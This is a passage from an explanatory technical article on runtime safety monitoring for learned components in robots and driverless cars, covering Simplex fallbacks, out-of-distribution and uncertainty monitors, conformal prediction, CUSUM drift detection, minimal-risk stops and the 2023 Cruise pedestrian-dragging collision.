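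The model also assumes that value can be added across stages, so a surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in another. This is plausible for metres of pavement but less so for pedestrians, since finding two doesn't make up for missing a third.

### The same condition in physical space

Δ is the limit of what the system can recover from. A state is recoverable exactly when the later stages can guarantee the remaining target. The safety check tests whether the next state will be recoverable even after the worst result.

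In the Simplex architecture, control engineers apply the same condition to physical states such as position and speed. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller (today often a learned one), a simpler verified fallback, and a monitor that decides which of the two acts. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. The architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers safely on critical systems.

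The safety argument depends on a recoverable region, a set of safe states from which the fallback always has an action that keeps the system in the set. The system starts inside this region. At each step, the monitor lets the learned controller act only if its command would keep the system in the region. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The system therefore never leaves the region, whatever the learned controller commands.

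For the delivery robot, which brakes at 2 m/s², a state is recoverable if the clear distance ahead is at least s²/4 metres, where s is the speed in metres per second. The robot needs 1 metre at its full speed of 2 m/s but only 0.25 metres at 1 m/s. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and switching takes no time. At full speed with an obstacle 1.1 metres ahead, the robot can still stop in time. If it continues at that speed until the next check, it travels another 0.2 metres and has only 0.9 metres left, which is too little. The monitor therefore has to test the state predicted for the next check and, at full speed, switch when the clear distance falls below 1.2 metres.

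The region also depends on what engineers assume about the surroundings. If they assume a pedestrian may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian can cover 1.5 metres in the second the robot takes to stop. The robot must then be at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian to be recoverable, and the monitor has to switch at 2.85 metres.

Some designs build this margin into the regions. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) confines the main controller to an inner region. When the state leaves that region, a backup controller must take over before the state leaves a larger outer region.

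### Calculating the recoverable region

The robot's region follows from one formula, but most systems need an approximation. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used an ellipsoid for a pendulum that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The ellipsoid contains the states for which

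xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the true recoverable region. The monitor only has to calculate one number, which took less than 0.4 microseconds. Near 0 the pendulum is close to upright, and at 1 the fallback takes over. In one test, a push left a small neural network steering the pendulum towards a fall. The monitor switched, and the fallback brought the pendulum back.

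Nesti and colleagues point out that a sound monitor should test the predicted next state, as in the robot example, because one bad command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback can't recover. They left this step out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never arose in their tests. They also simulated recoveries from the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 percent. The fallback recovered from every state they tried, though they note that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

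In their measurements, the full exchange with the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, which qualifies the usual assumption that a network's running time is predictable. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the monitor also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time.

Where the equations are too complicated, engineers can set the boundary by experiment. Nesti and colleagues did this for a small rover with a laser scanner. As an obstacle entered zones closer to the rover, the fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. This prevented a collision with a wall when the rover approached at about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. But the team made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two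 metres wide. The rover's safety depends on tests done at particular speeds and on a particular floor.

A third method, run-time reachability, recalculates the boundary as the system moves. In each control period, the monitor works out every state the system could reach in the next few moments, given uncertainty about its motion and surroundings. It switches the system to the conservative mode if any of those states is dangerous or lies outside the recoverable region. This method can be less cautious than using a fixed region because it considers only the current situation.

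The drawback is computing time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the calculation encloses curved sets of states in simpler shapes, and the extra space inside those shapes grows at every step. Methods that fit the sets more tightly are usually too slow to run on board. If the calculation doesn't finish within the control period, the system loses its safety check, so the monitor is a critical task that needs its own bound on execution time.

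### A proof that held in simulation and failed on the pavement

Jäger and colleagues did the slow calculations in advance. Their robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of the path. For each range of path curvature, they calculated which combinations of sideways error and heading error the fallback could recover from. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. As the robot moves, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and looks up which states are recoverable throughout that stretch.

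The design has two fallbacks, a slower one that can recover from a larger set of states and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The monitor lets the main controller act if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. In simulation, this let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each fallback was used alone.

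To test the switch, they reversed the main controller's steering commands. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, one step was far too little. The table combines the results for three choices of fallback (the slower, the faster and both together) on three circular paths.

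| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Switches to a fallback | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the proof was valid only for a robot that responds instantly. A longer look-ahead made up for the real robot's slower response, but the team found the right length by trial, so the evidence for the real robot's safety comes from testing. If the 70 switches in the last row were independent, they would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of about 4 percent.

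The team then gave control to a neural network they had trained to imitate a human driver, and set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, with about one brief switch per run. In the tests on circular paths, the monitor always finished within the 50-millisecond control period, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst over 81,749 decisions. The team has not yet explained why the worst case took almost 150 times as long as the average.

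### Letting the fallback use learned outputs

A fallback that uses no learned components may stop a car unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues started from a driverless-car design whose fallback detects obstacles by laser, using a conventional algorithm. The algorithm provably finds any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the learned perception system misses such an obstacle, the fallback brakes the car to a halt. But the fallback can't detect lane markings, so it also brakes for harmless objects in the next lane.

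Their new version lets the fallback use the output of a learned lane detector, which safety standards normally forbid. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the lane detector neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. When only the obstacle detector fails, the fallback protects the car as before.

When both detectors fail, a car with the new design is more likely to crash than one with the old design, but no more likely than one with no fallback. Suppose a lane error causes a crash 10 percent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50 percent of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the fallback half the time. With both faults present, the paper's formulas give a crash probability of 10 percent for the old design, 32.5 percent for the new one and 55 percent with no fallback.

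In simulation, the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle in the car's own lane. The car crashed in all 10 runs without a fallback, but never with the old or new fallback design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the old design completed 1 of 10 routes and the new one completed 7, and neither crashed. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position back to the route planner instead of braking at once, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

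The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests also assumed correct lane detection. The independence condition only rules out one detector feeding the other, so both can still be affected by a shared cause. In the simulated car, a single learned driving model produced both detectors' outputs from the same camera and laser data, so bad weather could affect both.

### Whether a learned component has a worst case

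The staged model needs a guaranteed value for every learned component it uses, but such guarantees remain rare for neural networks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that methods for proving that small input changes won't alter a network's output work only when the network has few neurons or few of its inputs change. Modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. The paper concludes that existing work doesn't achieve provable guarantees, and proposes statistical ones instead.

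A statistical floor is weaker than the model requires. Suppose each implementation yields at least v in 99.9 percent of runs. In a computation with ten stages, the probability that at least one stage yields less than v can be as high as 1 percent. A robot that runs ten such computations a second could then have a shortfall every ten seconds on average, although not every shortfall would cause a missed target. The 99.9 percent figure also applies only to the mix of conditions that engineers sampled, and a foggy week would change that mix.

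The position had not changed much by October 2026. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write that complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach". Baruah, who helped make the demand for value bounds in 2020, is a co-author. They recommend a Simplex design, which limits what the learned part can do without requiring proof that its output is good.

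Setting v to zero represents this choice in the staged model. The safety check then becomes Δ ≥ r, so the later stages must be able to meet the whole remaining target alone. The survey robot fails this check because its second pass guarantees only 7 of the 10 metres. If the slow second pass could guarantee all 10, the robot could try any learned method first and risk only losing time. Even a crude guarantee for the fast first pass can help, since 3 metres, half of its typical value, would be enough to pass the check.

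Setting v to zero still assumes that the worst output is useless but harmless. This assumption is justified in a Simplex system because a bad command lasts for one control period, the motors limit its effect, and the monitor has checked that the fallback can recover from the result. For some digital outputs, an independent check can justify the same assumption. Zheng and colleagues propose that a language model should suggest programs, specifications or proofs, and that a conventional tool should check each one before anyone relies on it, so that a failed proof wastes only the time spent on it.

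Open-ended text has neither safeguard. No agreed scale measures the value of a medical answer or a piece of advice, no proof checker can approve it, and no physical limit bounds what a reader may do with it. Zheng and colleagues say that formal verification of large models and open-ended components faces severe problems of specification as well as size. A floor of zero holds only until the system releases the text. Before release, the state is recoverable because the system can still replace the draft with a safer reply, but no fallback can take back dangerous instructions once someone has read them.

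## Detecting that a learned component has left its envelope

A learned component's mistakes are harder to detect than an overrun, which a timer catches immediately. If the delivery robot's network misses a pedestrian, it outputs "empty pavement", which is also the correct output for most images. A monitor that could always tell the wrong outputs from the correct ones would have to be better than the network at finding pedestrians, and the robot could use the monitor instead.

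Practical monitors rely on indirect evidence, which can be inputs unlike the training data, uncertainty inside the component, disagreement with an independent source, or consequences in the world. Roughly speaking, the evidence gets stronger in that order but also arrives later.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest input monitor checks a written rule, and engineers can often measure how well it works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for cars in Germany. If half of all uses outside the envelope are trips abroad, and the car detects 99 percent of those trips, the rule catches 49.5 percent of all uses outside the envelope.

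Many changes break no written rule, so engineers also compare inputs with the training data statistically. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits of a normal approach. Another measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges in each image, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. A third used the network's internal activity. The table gives the results as percentages of 2,212 test images.

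| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| Internal activity | 4.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 10.5 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the network's errors, at the price of rejecting nearly a third of all images needlessly. The two input monitors did little better than chance. The network was wrong on 20 percent of images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be justified 20 percent of the time. The position monitor's rejections were justified 22 percent of the time and the image-statistics monitor's 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for the monitor of internal activity. (In fairness to the position monitor, its job is to enforce the conditions the network was designed for,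 whether or not the network would have coped outside them.)

The image-statistics monitor is more useful when something has altered the image. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29 percent of images. The monitor caught 96 percent of those errors, but only by rejecting almost everything, including 94 percent of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare, though they consider the overall rate of needless rejections too high for safety-critical use. Under a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of images, but the monitor caught only 16 percent of those errors because most of the blurred images still had ordinary statistics.

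### Whether unusual inputs are the right target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should aim to catch the component's errors, and that detecting unusual inputs is a poor substitute. They illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7 percent of the original photographs correctly, but its accuracy falls to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent as the photographs become brighter.

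A monitor that recognised every brightened photograph would reject all those at the mildest level of brightening, though the network classifies 80% of them correctly. It would accept all unaltered photographs, though the network gets 6% of them wrong. So even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would discard correct outputs and pass wrong ones. Guérin and colleagues add that there is no objective brightness at which a photograph becomes unusual, whereas an output is wrong if it differs from the known answer.

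Their proposal is limited because engineers can only measure errors on examples that somebody has collected and labelled. *Integrating Testing* points out that engineers can measure how often a detector of unusual inputs raises a false alarm on ordinary data, but not what share of all unusual inputs it would catch, because no data set represents everything that might turn up. Similarly, they can't measure what share of all errors a monitor tuned to known errors would catch.

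In the runway experiment, when the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the network was wrong on 82 percent of them. The monitor of internal activity, which was designed to catch errors, caught only 6 percent of these errors, while the crude image-statistics monitor rejected every image. It therefore seems sensible to judge all monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues propose, but to test them on altered data too and to keep a crude input check in front of any subtler monitor.

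### The component's own uncertainty

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible label, and the simplest uncertainty monitor rejects an output if the highest probability is below a threshold. Another method trains several copies of the network and measures how much their outputs differ. A third compares the network's internal activity with its activity during training. The runway monitor used this third method, recording the range of activity that accompanied correct detections and flagging anything outside it.

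Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why such methods often fail on unfamiliar objects. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. Given a picture of an aeroplane, it calculates which label fits better, and it may be very confident if the aeroplane happens to have one of those features. In their tests of 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unusual ones. The methods can also flag ordinary images as unusual, because a model can be legitimately uncertain about a photograph that contains several objects.

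Detection based on a network's internal activity has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance from the training data ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. According to the National Academies, a system can detect a novel object only if it has learned features that represent the object differently from known ones.

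The usual remedies help less than one might expect:

- *Larger models.* Even the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, trained on data from across the internet, left an error of over 5 percent in the hardest comparison. No monitor of that model's features could have removed it.
- *More training data.* As the data accumulate, fewer versions of the model remain consistent with them. The copies then agree more, even about strange inputs, so their disagreement becomes a worse warning sign.
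- *Training on odd examples.* Engineers can train a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images. In one test this reduced its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have been able to handle.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check. Engineers identify the internal features that the network's final stage relies on, and the system discards any output when those features are absent. The check is meant to catch images that look valid and yield a confident answer even though the network has not detected the features it needs. The European aviation regulator's guidance lists this internal representation as a monitoring target, alongside the input and the output.

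### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that has a chosen chance of containing the right one. A robot's designers might choose 99 percent.

1. They set aside 999 labelled images that they did not use in training.
2. They give each image a score for how poorly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.
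3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold.
4. For each new image, the set contains every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. In general, with n other images and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is their ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest score.

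The guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one will produce large sets. A large set is a sign of uncertainty, and the robot could slow down whenever "pedestrian" is in the set for an object ahead. The proof does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new image and the earlier ones is equally likely.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate as a sum over all possible inputs, with each input weighted by how likely it is to arrive. The rate therefore changes with the weather even if the network doesn't. Suppose 98 percent of the designers' images show dry daylight, where the sets contain the right label 99.9 percent of the time, and 2 percent show fog, where they do so only 55 percent of the time. The average is

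0.98 × 99.9 + 0.02 × 55 = 99.0 percent

so the promise is kept overall, even though the sets are unreliable in fog. In a week when half the images are foggy, the average drops to 77 percent. The method gives no warning of this, because it calculates each set from the old threshold.

The National Academies therefore want engineers to calibrate uncertainty on the conditions a system meets after deployment. Engineers could keep a separate threshold for each condition, and Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on conformal bounds that vary with the state of the system. But the robot would then have to detect whether it was in fog, which is the original problem.

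### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

An uncertain classifier can pass its input to a slower, more reliable one. *IDK Cascades* (2017) arranges classifiers in a sequence. Each one labels the input if it is confident enough and otherwise answers "I don't know" (IDK) and passes the input on. The last one, which can be a person, must always give a label. This fallback applies to a single input, so the whole system need not change mode, although a long run of "I don't know" answers would be a reasonable trigger for doing so.

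Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, work out when such a sequence saves time. In their example, a fast classifier takes 5 units of time and gives a label for 60 percent of inputs, and a slow one takes 10 units and always gives a label. Trying the fast one first takes on average

5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units

compared with 10 for the slow one alone. The worst case rises from 10 units to 15, so a system with a deadline of 12 would have to go straight to the slow classifier.

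The fast classifier takes 5 units of time on every run and saves 10 when it succeeds, so it is worth trying only if it succeeds more than half the time. If fog cut its success rate to 20 percent, the average time would rise to 13 units. *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2023) addresses this risk by designing sequences of classifiers whose average time grows only within set bounds when the predicted success rates are wrong.

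Adding another classifier may not help. Suppose one succeeds on 60 percent of inputs and a second on 80 percent. If they are independent, the second succeeds on 80 percent of the inputs that the first passes on to it. But two classifiers that process the same image at different resolutions may fail on the same images. If the second succeeds on every input the first does, plus another 20 percent of all inputs, it succeeds on only (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 50 percent of the inputs it receives.

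With a language model, the timing of the decision also matters. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models to produce a marker that means "I don't know". The marker worked better at the end of an answer than at the beginning or in place of the answer, apparently because the model could then use most of the response as evidence. But the system then has to wait for the full answer before it can pass the question on.

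### Disagreement with an independent source

The calculations above count any label as a success, so they don't cover a classifier that is confident and wrong. Baruah and Burns, in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, treat such an answer as a fault. To tolerate one fault, the system needs the same label from two classifiers that can check each other. If they disagree, it runs a final classifier that the designers trust. Agreement between two classifiers that share a sensor may not count, because they may be unable to check each other.

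Checking takes time, but the system can reduce it by choosing each classifier based on the previous result. In one example, four classifiers take 1, 48, 25 and 25 units of time. On half of the inputs only the first two give a label, and on the other half only the last two do. Running them in a fixed order takes 74 units on average. If the system skips the 48-unit classifier whenever the 1-unit classifier answers "I don't know", the average falls to 50.

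The value of agreement between components depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 1 percent of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 image in 10,000. If a tenth of each classifier's errors have a common cause, such as glare from a low sun, both are wrong on at least 1 in 1,000.

An independent check also has its own detection delay. In the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the check used laser scans that arrived only twice a second, so an obstacle could go unnoticed for up to half a second.

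The researchers also prove that the check loses its guarantee if it uses an output that the learned detector depends on. Suppose a faulty image-processing step makes the detector miss an obstacle, and a miss causes a crash half the time if nothing intervenes. An independent check reduces the probability of a crash to zero. If the check uses the same faulty step and fails half the time as a result, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 percent.

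A monitor can share a component's blind spots even without any such link in the design. It may have learned from the same data, or it may read signals that the fault has already corrupted. Dario and colleagues' monitor of internal activity did badly on altered images, which they attribute to its dependence on the network that the alterations had disrupted. They also note that complex vision tasks may have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so a truly independent source can be hard to find.

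### Consequences in the world

A monitor can measure the results of the component's behaviour without examining its internal workings. The monitor on the pavement robot built by Jäger and colleagues acted on the robot's position and heading, regardless of the neural network's confidence. Such a monitor can catch faults that nobody foresaw.

The monitor can detect a fault only after it has had an effect, and by then the system may be unable to recover. Steering errors build up gradually, which gives the monitor time to act, but failing to detect a pedestrian may cause no measurable deviation until the collision.

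A system can get earlier evidence by checking its predictions against what happens. A driverless car predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, and the National Academies note that it can see where they actually went within a few seconds. If the car uses conformal prediction to draw regions that each have a 99 percent chance of containing the true position, about 1 prediction in 100 should miss. Conformal prediction alone can't show that conditions have shifted, but a rise in the count of misses to 1 in 10 would. The car makes no prediction for a pedestrian it never detected, however, so these counts would not reveal the most dangerous errors.

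### Why most alarms can be false

The tests above contain many errors, whereas a typical-case assumption should rarely fail in service. When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the assumption fails in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and the monitor detects 95 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other steps. In a million steps:

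- 100 steps are failures, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 steps are normal, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. At ten steps a second, the robot would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. If each alarm slowed it for ten seconds, it would spend more than half its time in conservative mode.

Catching more failures would barely help, because even a monitor that caught every one would still have only 1 real alarm in 101. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,500 normal steps. None of the runway monitors comes close to that rate, and even the best rejected 8 percent of the images that the network got right.

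The probability that an alarm is real also depends on conditions. If the assumption fails in 1 step out of 10 in fog, then 91 percent of the same monitor's alarms in fog are real. A designer could therefore let the monitor switch modes more readily when a weather forecast or humidity sensor suggests fog.

### Accumulating evidence over time

Many failures last more than one step, so a monitor can wait for several suspicious readings before it raises an alarm. The delivery robot, for example, waits for four low-contrast images in a row. If each image had an independent 1 percent chance of looking foggy by accident, four in a row would do so about once in 100 million tries. But the rule discards evidence, because a single clear image resets the count, however bad the others were.

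CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", makes better use of the readings. Let x be the amount by which an image's contrast is below its usual average, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. After each image the monitor updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In clear weather x averages 0, so S tends to fall by 0.5 per image and stays near zero. If light fog lowers the average contrast by one standard deviation, x averages 1 and S rises by about 0.5 per image. The 0.5 in the formula is half the shift the designer wants to detect. If readings are normally distributed, this choice makes each step add the logarithm of the ratio of the reading's likelihood in fog to its likelihood in clear weather.

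A threshold of h = ln(N) keeps the average time between false alarms at or above N images. For N = 10,000, h is 9.2, and S takes about 9.2 / 0.5 = 18 images to reach it after the fog arrives. This bound is cautious, since a finer approximation gives a threshold of about 7.4 for one false alarm per 10,000 images, with a delay of about 15 images.

A monitor that checked each image separately would take far longer to detect the same shift. To limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 images, it could react only to readings more than 3.7 standard deviations from the average. After the shift, about 1 image in 300 would be that extreme, so it would take about 300 images on average to raise an alarm.

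Making CUSUM's false alarms much rarer adds little detection delay. The table shows the simple formula's results for a one-standard-deviation shift at ten images a second.

| Average time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 images (17 minutes) | 18 images (1.8 seconds) |
| 1 million images (28 hours) | 28 images (2.8 seconds) |
| 100 million images (116 days) | 37 images (3.7 seconds) |

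The detection delay depends mainly on the size of the shift, because it is inversely proportional to the square of that size. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 images, a monitor tuned to a shift of half a standard deviation needs about 74 images to detect it, while one tuned to a shift of three standard deviations needs only 2 or 3. The robot would therefore detect dense fog almost at once but might travel 3.6 metres at full speed before detecting light fog. Detection is only part of the total time a switch takes.

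The same method works for counts. Suppose 1 percent of a car's conformal predictions normally miss, and the designers want to detect a rise to 10 percent. Each miss adds ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.3 to the total, and each success subtracts ln(0.99 / 0.90), or about 0.1. With a threshold of 9.2, four misses in a row raise an alarm. After a rise to 10 percent, the alarm takes about 64 predictions on average.

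CUSUM can't help with an isolated failure, such as one missed pedestrian on a clear day, because there is no run of evidence to add up. These figures are also valid only if successive readings are independent, and readings from a moving camera are not. A plain grey wall lowers the contrast of every image until the robot has passed it, so S can climb to the threshold in clear weather. Designers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on recorded journeys, and may need a higher threshold than the formula gives, which lengthens the delay.

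## When the conservative mode is itself safe

A correct alarm is useful only if the system then switches to something safe. The fallback is usually a different controller, model or person, so engineers need separate evidence that it will be safe when it takes over.

The fallback has to meet four conditions:

- *It works from the state in which it takes over.* Braking can't prevent a collision if the pedestrian is already within the delivery robot's stopping distance.
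- *It does not need whatever has just failed.* Fog doesn't blind the robot's ultrasonic sensor, but a fallback that steered by camera would fail along with the neural network.
- *It has the resources it needs*, such as processor time, battery power and control of the brakes. A human fallback has to be available and paying attention.
- *It is safe for as long as it has to run.* At 0.5 metres per second, a robot with 20 minutes of battery left can travel 600 metres. If its depot is a kilometre away, it will halt somewhere on the way, so its designers also have to plan where it can halt safely.

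Nesti and colleagues protect the fallback's resources by dividing one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, and the monitor and fallback run in the other, which also handles the sensors and motors. A hypervisor reserves cache and memory bandwidth for each part, so a crash or overload on the Linux side should not leave the fallback short of resources. However, each device must be managed by one part or the other, which can reduce performance.

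### Stopping as a fallback for driverless cars

The usual fallback for a driverless car is to stop. This puts it in a minimal risk condition, a term defined in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of driving automation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The car may have to stop because it has broken down, its automated system has failed, or a human driver hasn't responded to a request to take over. It may also have left its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for, which is roughly its envelope.

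A "minimal risk condition" does not necessarily minimize risk. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop, and that J3016, the standard that defines it, explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Whether the stop is safe depends largely on where it happens.

Suppose a car stops in its lane, and the drivers behind take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 6 m/s². On a city street at 11 m/s (25 mph), they need

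11 × 1.5 + 11² / (2 × 6) = 27 metres

to stop. On a motorway at 30 m/s, they need 120 metres. If a bend hides the stopped car until they are 80 metres away, the city drivers have plenty of room, but the motorway drivers hit the car at about 22 m/s. Stopping on a level crossing is dangerous at any speed.

The stop must also remain safe until someone moves the car, which may take an hour. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. An emergency can also cause the stop. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that police may divert a driverless truck onto a route outside its operational design domain, where it may have to enter a minimal risk condition. The truck could then block the detour.

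UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The UN texts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance which says that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

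The choice is therefore left largely to manufacturers, who have to justify it in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The rules rely more on such arguments and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records. That monitoring may have a gap. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the required condition in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. (A collision would presumably be reportable on other grounds.)

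### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise (2024), published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian crossing against the signal paused in the lane to the left of the Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table gives times relative to when the Cruise car hit her.

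| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
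| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking the moment she landed. Braking after that moment but sooner than it did might have reduced her injuries from the first impact, though the dragging had separate causes.

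The car's software chose its response to a collision based on the estimated severity. A frontal impact with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe, and the car would move to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The software used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. But the pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the car's side.

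A second error made the car move. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

Two of the four conditions were not met. The fallback relied on the tracking system, which had just lost the pedestrian. As a result, the fallback also started in a state where pulling over was unsafe, because the pedestrian was under the car. A lack of resources was not the problem, since Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, and the car had not registered any degraded state before the collision.

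Cruise ranked such degraded states by how well the car could still drive. A car with a moderate malfunction would pull over to a safe place, while one that had lost all its main driving functions would stop quickly in its lane. This ranking makes sense when the danger is a fault in the car, but here the car could drag the trapped woman because it could still drive. It never detected that someone was trapped, and stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. Without that signal, Koopman notes, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

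Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Operators connected to its video within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. If it had waited, it could still have pulled over later. Suppose moving with someone under the car would do 1,000 times as much harm as blocking the lane while an operator checks. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 1,000. After a collision with an object that isn't a vehicle, the chance is surely much higher. Exponent likewise concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

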